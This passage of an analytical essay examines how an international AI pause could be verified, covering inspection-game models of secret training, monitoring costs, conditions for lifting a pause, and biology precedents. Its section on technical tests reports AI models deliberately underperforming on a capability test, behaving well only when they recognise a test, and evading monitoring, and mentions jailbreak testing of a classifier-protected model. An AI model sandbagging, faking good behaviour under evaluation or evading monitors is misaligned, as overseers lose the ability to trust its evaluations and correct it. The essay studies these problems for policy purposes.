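The danger of a secret lead therefore depends on what the party holding it can do before the leader returns. If Brenia could use a better model to break into Aldova's networks or sabotage its data centres, two years would be more than enough. But Brenia gains little in this example if the only benefit is being first to the most advanced AI. The result also depends on the follower being as weak as Gan assumes. A rival with as much compute as the leader wouldn't fall back in the same way.

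A cap that allowed slow progress could prevent the follower from overtaking the leader. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. To do this, it needs to devote only about 0.9% of its compute to making models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. But the follower would still close almost all of the gap by copying, leaving the leader almost no time to respond.

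### How far China is behind

In practice, how long the other side has to respond depends first on the gap between American and Chinese AI, and estimates of that gap differ widely. The AI Futures Project puts it at 4 to 8 months, which is consistent with what Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee, that leading Chinese models were behind American ones by "several months or more". President Trump has claimed that the US leads by a year or more.

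At the other extreme, AI News reported that the performance gap measured by Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had narrowed to a margin that changes with each major release. Anthropic, which favours tighter controls on chip exports, describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models but says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power.

If copying supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of twice the lag. A four-month lag would then take eight months to close, and a one-year lag would take two years. If the countries are about level, as the Stanford comparison suggests, there is no lag to close.

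These estimates don't all measure the same thing. A small difference in test scores can take a long time to close, and a follower that trains on a leader's output may do well on tests without being able to make the next advance itself. Published scores also exclude unreleased models. For a pause, it would be more useful to know how fast each country could advance without access to the other's models and methods, but nobody has published a good estimate of that.

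### A planned restart or an open-ended halt

If a hidden project gets closer every month, a longer pause gives it more chances to succeed. This is one reason Plan A includes a planned restart. In Gan's summary of the timetable, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let AI advance under supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there, and restart in 2040. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 without the agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

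The project's other reason is that it expects any such treaty to collapse eventually. An orderly restart would then be safer than a sudden race, particularly if each side had accumulated chips during the pause. The project also proposes a way to destroy that computing capacity if the agreement breaks down. And it thinks more capable AI, developed under supervision, could help with safety research. Supervised progress before 2035 would also make the agreement harder to exploit, because a hidden AI project would have to catch up with AI that was still improving.

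Scher and colleagues propose a halt with no end date. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might not be enough because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. They also want time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Leaders could end the halt sooner if the problems turned out to be easier than expected. If AI is used to do the safety research, they argue, early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and systems that are good enough may not be trustworthy.

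They list secret state projects among the main threats to their agreement, and admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a hidden superintelligence project against the danger of abandoning the long halt and building superintelligence themselves.

The two camps disagree less than their proposed dates suggest. When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one collaborator preferred to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. He suggested restricting the supply of computing power instead of building many new data centres, and thought this could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. A Plan A co-author replied that a long halt was a serious option and might be better than Plan A. Another critic wanted to use the extra decades to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. The same co-author doubted that this could reach most of the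 population within 30 years, or probably even 60.

Gan's risk estimates partly support both positions. In his scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a mutual pause of 12 months, 7% after 24, 2.3% after 36 and 1.5% after 48. By these numbers, most of the benefit comes in the first three years, which favours Plan A. But Gan assumes that safety research advances at a steady, known rate, which Scher and colleagues doubt. He also assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced stage removes the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

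A fixed end date protects against cheating that starts late. In Gan's 36-month pause, a secret programme that starts in the last four months cannot catch up before the leader restarts. An open-ended halt has no such final period. But a fixed date offers little protection against a project that starts early. If a hidden project with 2% of the follower's compute needs about 25 months to pass the frozen level, it would do so less than halfway through Plan A's five-year pause, and long before the end of a halt lasting decades. Within two years, the three imperfect checks in the earlier illustration would have exposed between 59% and 88% of hidden projects.

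## When monitoring deters secret training

Monitoring can protect a pause even if it would miss many hidden projects, because the risk of being caught may deter Brenia from starting one. Brenia's decision depends on what it expects to gain from secret training, what it would lose if Aldova found out, and how likely it thinks discovery is. Game theorists study such choices as inspection games.

### A simple inspection game

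An inspection game pits an inspector with limited resources against a party that has promised to follow a rule but might profit from breaking it. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced these games in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms agreements, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal as an inspection scheme that induces the other side to obey.

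Let G be what Brenia gains, compared with obeying, if its secret training succeeds. Let L be what it loses, again compared with obeying, if Aldova catches it in time, and let p be the chance of that. Brenia does better by cheating if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once p reaches G / (G + L). If G is 4 and L is 6, Aldova needs a 40% chance of catching Brenia. A heavier penalty allows weaker monitoring. If L is 12, a 25% chance is enough, but if L is 1, Aldova needs an 80% chance.

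False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, because a party that obeys may be punished anyway. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest Brenia 10% of the time and Aldova responds as it would to real cheating. In the first example, Brenia then loses 0.6 on average by obeying, and the chance of catching a real violation has to rise from 40% to 46%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) recommends modelling both false alarms and missed violations, since inspectors usually lack the resources to watch everything.

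Inspections also cost money, so if Brenia always obeyed, Aldova would stop inspecting, and then Brenia would cheat. The usual solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act unpredictably. Suppose an inspection costs Aldova 1 and always exposes any cheating under way, which saves Aldova a loss of 20. With Brenia's payoffs from the first example, Aldova inspects 40% of the time and Brenia cheats 5% of the time. Aldova can prevent even that 5% by committing in advance to inspect slightly more often than 40%, a strategy called inspector leadership. This is a good reason to write the inspection rate into a pause agreement rather than let each government decide every year whether inspections are worth the money.

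A fixed number of visits creates another problem, because the other side can tell when they have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises Dresher's original game, in which the inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer period and the other side can count them. If Aldova has three visits a year and uses the last one in September, Brenia knows that nobody will come before January.

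### The price of deterrence

For an AI pause, p has to be the chance of finding secret training within the response window. Gan connects the two in a game between a leader and a follower, here Aldova and Brenia. They first agree on how much monitoring to pay for, then each chooses whether to pause or train in secret. The table gives the value of each outcome before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

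| | Brenia pauses | Brenia trains |
|---|---|---|
| Aldova pauses | 2.5 each | Aldova 0.6, Brenia 3.2 |
| Aldova trains | Aldova 3.2, Brenia 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan derives these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one trains and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

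Without monitoring, each country does better by training, whether or not the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0. Each would get 1.5 more if both paused. If Brenia cheats during the pause, it gains another 0.7 if it succeeds, but loses the 1.5 if Aldova catches it in time and restarts its own training. By the simple inequality, Aldova needs about a 32% chance (0.7 / 2.2) of timely detection to deter Brenia from cheating.

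Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that it would produce if a country were cheating. The findings come at random, so the chance of at least one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, the countries need

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so m has to be about 0.032. Monitoring this weak would take 31 months on average to expose a secret programme, but it still deters because the chance of exposure within the 12 months is nearly one in three.

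Each unit of m costs each country 27, and neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. The most monitoring they will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month, which means an average wait of 18 months for a finding. As computing power grows and the response window shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating rises toward this limit. At month 18, it costs each country about 1.46, which makes the pause barely better than a race. It reaches the limit at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth.

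The date depends on the cost of monitoring and on how similar the two countries are.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
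| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from copying instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race instead of half | 2.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the 36-month length of the planned pause sets the limit. A breakout that starts after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, deterring a breakout on the first day would cost each country 1.72, more than the 1.5 it would gain.

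These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The dates depend heavily on the value of control. By his formulas, cooperation would last until about month 30 if control were worth 3 instead of 4, but only until about month 12 if it were worth 6. A government that thinks advanced AI will decide who dominates the world would therefore be much harder to deter than one that sees it mainly as an industry.

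Enough monitoring also makes an honest pause possible, but it doesn't guarantee one. If Aldova expects Brenia to cheat, it still does better by training too, so both countries could sign the agreement, pay for the inspectors and keep training anyway.

### What a 32% chance would take

A 32% chance seems modest compared with the detection rates in the earlier illustrations. In one of them, inspectors using three imperfect checks with a shared blind spot found 53% of secret projects in the first year. But that figure is an average across projects the checks could never find and projects they had an 88% chance of finding. If Brenia knows that its project is in the blind spot, it faces no risk of detection, however high the average is. Only states whose projects inspectors would probably find have a reason to hold back.

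Informants alone could provide the 32% annual chance of detection if the project were large enough. If each member of staff has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a year, about 380 staff would be enough. But at the rate suggested by the Soviet biological weapons programme, it would take about 5,400, more than the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate work at all the leading AI companies combined.

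### Deterrence and prevention

If monitoring is just strong enough to deter Brenia at the start of the pause, a breakout attempt would still have a 68% chance of success. The agreement relies on Brenia judging a 32% chance of failure to be too great a risk.

More monitoring would help, but even if both countries bought as much as they were willing to at this price, a breakout on the first day would still succeed about 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each country 5.2 for a pause that gains it 1.5. Monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper before they would agree to that. Two years into the pause, with a window of 5.74 months, the same level of protection would cost each country 10.8.

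The difference matters because Brenia may train secretly even when obeying has the higher expected payoff in the model. Its leaders might value control more than Aldova assumed, or a company might start a secret run without telling them. They might also underestimate the chance that inspectors will detect cheating in time. If they think it is 16% when it is really 32%, cheating looks worth 0.84 × 3.2 + 0.16 × 1.0, or about 2.85, while obeying is worth only 2.5. Aldova therefore has to convince Brenia that its monitoring works. It may be reluctant to explain how its spies would find a data centre, because that would also show Brenia what to hide.

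I think a government deciding whether to join a pause should ask for both figures. The 32% is relevant if the government trusts its estimate of the other side's motives, but the 68% is more important if a single successful breakout would be a disaster.

### Whether Aldova would really restart

So far, Aldova has always responded to a finding by restarting its own training. If Brenia doesn't believe Aldova would do this, a finding doesn't hurt Brenia, and no amount of monitoring will deter Brenia from training secretly.

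In Gan's main example, Aldova's threat to restart is believable because restarting is worth 1.0 to Aldova and waiting is worth 0.6. Compared with waiting, Aldova regains an equal share of control by joining the race, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. But its development costs rise by 0.6, and it loses another 0.2 because its survival is at greater risk.

This calculation reverses if the risk of catastrophe when both countries race is above about 53% and the other numbers stay the same. Aldova then does better to wait and let Brenia win, and Brenia can work this out too. So a threat to restart is hardest to believe when it comes from the people most worried about AI, who also have the strongest reasons to want a pause.

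The 40% risk in the main example is meant to represent how governments see a race. The risk in Gan's own simulation of AI development is 80%. With the simulated risks, the threat to restart doesn't become credible until 6.1 months into the pause, because safety research must first make a race more survivable. Cooperation can then hold until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

There can therefore be an earliest date, as well as a latest one, at which the threat to restart is enough to sustain an agreement. But the safety research that makes the threat sufficient happens during the pause, so something else would have to deter both countries from training secretly for the first six months.

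Lower risks don't solve the problem either. In a version where a race ends in catastrophe 28% of the time, the threat is credible immediately, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the countries will pay less for monitoring. Cooperation lasts 0.1 months at the original monitoring cost and 5.3 months at half that cost.

Aldova could instead threaten a penalty less dangerous than a race. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists sanctions, export controls, the loss of security guarantees or of shared AI benefits, and cyber or military attacks. In the main example, with a 32% chance of detection, deterring Brenia would take a penalty of 2.2, the same as its loss from a restart. A penalty of 1 would need a 70% chance of detection, and one below 0.7 wouldn't deter Brenia even if Aldova were certain to catch it. Sanctions and export controls also hurt the country that imposes them, and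 an attack could start a war, so Brenia would also have to believe that Aldova would carry out those threats.

### What inspectors might learn

The cost of monitoring in Gan's game covers resources such as staff and equipment. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the bigger obstacle is what inspectors might learn. They suspect that the cost of monitoring rarely prevents an arms agreement, because it is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. Baker's rough estimate that inspecting large AI data centres would cost no more than existing nuclear inspections is consistent with this.

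In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough inspections, a state that cheated would be no better off than without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states might arm.

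This result is more optimistic than Gan's, in which cooperation fails once the response window is too short, because Coe and Vaynman allow inspections to become good enough to reveal cheating immediately and at no financial cost. In Gan's model, findings arrive at random and better monitoring costs more.

Real inspections reveal more than whether a party is complying. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and reporters could easily see under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain opposed the inspections this would have required. Its ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons and supplies it had, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

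Iraq may have obstructed inspectors before 2003 partly to protect Saddam Hussein. To be sure that the weapons programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons. The same office protected Saddam himself, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown and had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact people plotting against him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Aldova could make the same mistake if Brenia turned inspectors away from a military data centre.

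Inspecting AI data centres could expose secrets other than the size of a training run, including model parameters, training methods, users' conversations and possibly military work. Leaks would also shorten the response window. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, if inspections let the follower copy the leader 25% faster, catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 10.7, and the countries would need about 12% more monitoring to deter a breakout. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

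Their solution, also proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is a sealed computer cluster, such as the neutral data centre described earlier. It would run agreed tests and release only a short result, such as whether the training run was permitted. Fixed tests are safest. Letting human inspectors design new tests as they go would catch more unexpected tricks but create more opportunities for leaks.

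The INF Treaty is a precedent for negotiating limited inspections. The United States first proposed inspecting almost any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the inspections would reveal enough.

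Confidential checks work like a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman agree that such an inspector could in principle remove the conflict, if both sides trust it not to hide evidence or pass secrets to the other side. A sealed cluster needs the same trust, because either side might suspect a hidden flaw in the chips.

Even a perfect sealed cluster could examine only the work that operators submitted to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a sensible cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching secret training in a declared data centre but only a 10% chance of finding an undeclared one, Brenia would build an undeclared one. Its chance of being caught would then be 10%, far below the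 32% needed to deter it.

Raising the 10% might require inspectors to enter military bases and other secret sites, where states have most to hide. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran left a similar gap, providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice on the grounds that Iran might have rejected inspections that could help an enemy choose targets. For AI, a narrow measurement might sometimes replace a visit. For example, a meter on a base's electricity supply could show whether the base used enough power for 10,000 chips while revealing little about what else was there.

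### Adding safety research to the agreement

The countries can also make cheating less attractive by making the pause more valuable. Gan suggests a verified commitment that, as long as both obey, the follower will do as much safety research as the leader. Without this commitment, the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast in his main simulation.

The simulated risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause then falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. When Gan applies the same cut to the game, the risk under a mutual pause falls from 10% to 6.8%, and the pause's value to each country rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This lowers the required chance of timely detection from 32% to about 27% and makes both countries willing to pay slightly more for monitoring. Cooperation can then last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, or until month 29.2 if the risk fell to 5%.

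Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring. The commitment still extends cooperation if the extra checks raise that cost by less than 27%. Gan thinks the increase could be small if the inspectors who verify the pause could also check the safety work. That may be optimistic, because the inspectors would have to judge whether the research was useful and whether some of it was really meant to make models more capable.

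The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the safety commitment makes only the mutual pause safer, because a follower that breaks out goes back to its own safety programme. This seems doubtful to me. The follower's researchers would remember what they had learned, so a breakout or a race would become safer too, and cheating would become more attractive. By Gan's formulas, if those two risks fell by half as much as the risk under the pause, cooperation would end at about month 13, which is earlier than with no safety commitment. The commitment would work better if a country that cheated lost some of the benefits, for instance if essential safety tools ran only in a jointly controlled data centre.

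## Conditions for lifting a pause because the danger has fallen

Supporters of a pause want it to end once advanced AI is safe enough to build. The parties to such an agreement would have to define "safe enough" and choose who decides when that standard has been met. Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined nine agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none provided for the agreement to end once a stated goal was achieved. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

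### Finke's seven conditions

Finke imagines a limit on training compute, agreed by the NATO countries and China, that rises each time the parties meet a lifting condition. He judges seven kinds of condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how closely the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies and governments try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability is how easily all the parties can agree that the condition holds.
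- Sovereignty is how much freedom the condition leaves each government, including the freedom to leave.
- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
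| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Rules to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety and preparedness, which includes expert consensus and technical tests, is the only condition with a high rating for accuracy, but it gets only a medium rating for verifiability. The four conditions that are easy to verify get a medium rating for accuracy at best. A date, for example, is easy to check because it doesn't measure the danger at all. Less accurate conditions aren't always easier to verify, since withdrawal after extraordinary events rates poorly on both criteria.

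Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes no country can switch off another's chips remotely, so a government that felt trapped could break the agreement and lose little except its reputation. Secret training is a reason to rank verifiability higher than he does, because a long dispute over whether a condition holds gives Brenia more time. His ratings are one researcher's judgement and don't cover how well each condition would work if somebody were training in secret.

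### Dates, experts and incidents

A fixed end date is hard to dispute, but developers can prepare for it by spending the last months of the pause buying chips and planning their largest runs. Finke thinks the limits might have to become stricter to offset this. Lobbyists also know when to press governments over an extension. Secret training can't make a date misleading, because a date doesn't imply that AI has become safer.

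Under an expert consensus condition, the parties appoint a council of AI safety experts that meets regularly and decides whether the limit can rise. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the pause, and end the pause unless the pause makes extinction substantially less likely. Governments could easily disagree with the council's decision. A government might worry more about unemployment than about AI escaping human control, or it might accept more risk. Governments could also game the process by appointing experts whose views they already know.

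It would matter less who appointed the judges if they had a narrower question to decide. Finke suggests a list of research problems modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A proof is right or wrong regardless of who picks the judges. But solving every problem on the list might still not make AI safe.

Even an honest council would see only declared models. If Brenia's hidden model started to deceive its trainers in a way that no weaker model had, Brenia's researchers couldn't warn the council without revealing the model.

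Counting incidents seems more objective. If existing AI systems cause little harm for several years, that is weak evidence that developers can control them. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A government could cause incidents to prolong the pause or conceal them to end it. It can also be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer is to blame.

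Finke's medium rating for accuracy seems too high here. During a pause, people use similar models for years and learn to prevent their familiar failures. Incidents could therefore become rare without anyone learning whether a more powerful model would be safe. A hidden model that Brenia used only for research would probably cause no public incidents.

### Technical tests and models that fail on purpose

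Technical tests come closest to measuring the danger directly. In the most ambitious of the three kinds Finke describes, researchers would extract the algorithms a model has learned and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. Many developers treat this as unachievable. In another, researchers would try to explain all of a model's outputs using a complete set of concepts people can understand, but they haven't agreed on what would count as success.

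The third kind already exists. Testers try to make a model produce harmful answers, and the model passes if they fail. Finke's example is *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model. Many got some harmful answers, but none got them on all ten test questions. When the developer opened a version to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The result of such a test depends on how many people try, for how long and for what reward. A government that wanted the pause to end could press for an easier test.

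A model can also distort its own test results. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, so a developer might train a model to fail, or the model might fail deliberately. In 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a goal that depended on its mathematical ability. When the model read that a high score would lead developers to remove that ability, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

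A model can pass a test of safe behaviour by recognising the test and behaving well until it ends. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one real task out of every 1,000. If testers give it 3,000 tasks, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if the model recognises 90% of the tasks as tests and behaves well in those, only the other 300 can expose a failure, and the chance falls to about 26%.

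This problem is likely to grow. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects models to become even more aware that they are being tested or trained, and the main methods of checking their behaviour to keep getting worse. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring.

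Testers who can modify a copy of the model have a partial remedy, which is to train it briefly on the task and see whether a hidden ability appears. In experiments published in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models and often recovered them with a few good examples. However, testers may not have good examples of tasks that no human can do, and they can't use this method without a copy of the model.

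### A joint project or rules to be written later

Governments could instead replace competing companies with one supervised project and keep everyone else under the old limit. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested such a project, or an agreed limit on how much AI could improve each year. Anyone can see whether a joint project exists, but it makes AI safer only indirectly, by removing the pressure to race. The project would still need its own rules for when to continue.

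If the agreement requires a particular country to take part, that country can prolong the pause by refusing to join. Brenia could also join and pass the joint project's methods to its hidden data centre. In Gan's model, a hidden project makes most of its progress by copying, so a joint project working above the old limit could be the best source for it to copy from.

Drafters who can't agree on any of these conditions can set the limits now and write the conditions later. The ozone treaties also split the work into two stages. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed its members to research but not to emissions cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would set the limits first instead, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. Waiting to write the conditions would let drafters first see how the limits affected safety research, but it would also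 give Brenia a reason to stall the negotiations if a deadlock kept Aldova paused.

### Five years or as long as necessary

Finke recommends a five-year pause, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for lifting it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end.

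He wants the parties to approve the conditions so that the organisation cannot impose rules that are too lax or too strict. If unanimous agreement seemed unlikely, approval by some of the parties could be enough. Extending the pause also requires agreement, so a government that wanted to resume training could end the pause by rejecting both the conditions and the extension, however dangerous AI still was.

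Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members could be free to resume before the newcomer was ready. The notice period works less well against secret training. In Gan's main example, a finding made two years into the pause has to come within 3.7 months of the start of secret training, even if Aldova can restart without notice.

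Scher and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who want to resume. They list four conditions that might show that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend.
- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
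- A globally monitored AI project exists and proceeds with caution.

Leaders could also require progress on social problems such as unemployment. Much of this resembles Finke's list, but a deadlock ends the pause after five years under Finke's plan, whereas it prolongs the halt under the MIRI proposal. A longer halt is safer if everyone is complying, but it gives a hidden project more time.

Evidence that the MIRI conditions had been met would also be limited, because during the halt researchers could build their record only on existing models and new ones below the compute limit. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in much more capable models. A perfect record on today's models might therefore be weak evidence of how the next generation would behave, and researchers would need some way to study more capable models without starting a race. Biologists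 faced a similar problem in the 1970s.

### Two moratoria in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or DNA from cancer-causing viruses, might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment should stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976.

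Scientists resumed recombinant DNA research without proof that it was safe. They did so because they could sort experiments by risk and prescribe laboratory safeguards for each group. They also developed weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Later, in a more direct test of the danger, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979.

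An AI pause could allow a similar exception for researchers to train a stronger model in a sealed, jointly supervised data centre and test whether safety methods still work on it. This would provide better evidence than tests on permitted models. But it would also create the kind of model the pause was meant to prevent, and a spy could steal it.

Berg later wrote that scientists had observed the moratorium everywhere, though no inspectors checked. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the rules that followed the moratorium by using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet approved. The public learned of it from an article in the journal Science that September.

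The Soviet Union had a far more serious programme, Biopreparat, which worked on making disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics. This work resembled one of the experiments that Berg had asked scientists to postpone. The organisers of Asilomar had left biological weapons off the agenda, and their conclusions about laboratory accidents did not depend on what the Soviet Union was hiding. The decision to lift an AI pause would depend more on such secrets, because the most capable model might be hidden.

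The second moratorium concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new abilities. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, but NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. A consultancy studied the risks and benefits, and an advisory board reported in 2016. The government made funding available again in December 2017, under rules that required a government panel to review the most dangerous proposals before officials funded them.

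The funding pause never covered private money or foreign governments' research, and its boundaries were open to dispute. In 2016 NIH decided that coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan fell outside the pause, and members of Congress later criticised that decision. The pause was later lifted, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

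Both moratoria ended with continuing supervision rather than a declaration that the danger was over. Ending a pause this way is easier to negotiate than the MIRI conditions, because the parties only have to agree on which work can resume and under what safeguards. But it is riskier for AI, because governments that lifted a pause too early might be unable to recall the models developers had trained since.

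### Limits based on perplexity

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules that would also let development continue in supervised steps. Pachocki wants AI companies to measure their progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

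log-perplexity = the average of −log p over the whole text

The table shows the scores Pachocki reports for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. Lower scores are better. The percentages are typical values of p, calculated assuming he uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
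| About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a specific achievement required before anyone crosses it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

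Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would not loosen as pre-training methods improved. Developers can also predict the final score of a large run from smaller ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could often avoid crossing the limit by accident.

But perplexity doesn't measure most of what happens after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their scores. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed OpenAI to build GPT-5.2. A developer could obey such a limit and look for improvements in the later stages of training.

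Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different test texts and divide words into tokens differently. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, while researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

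Even on a good shared test, scores must eventually stop improving because text is never completely predictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in score to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits would permit increasingly large jumps in ability. Inspectors also can't measure the perplexity of a model that Brenia hasn't declared.

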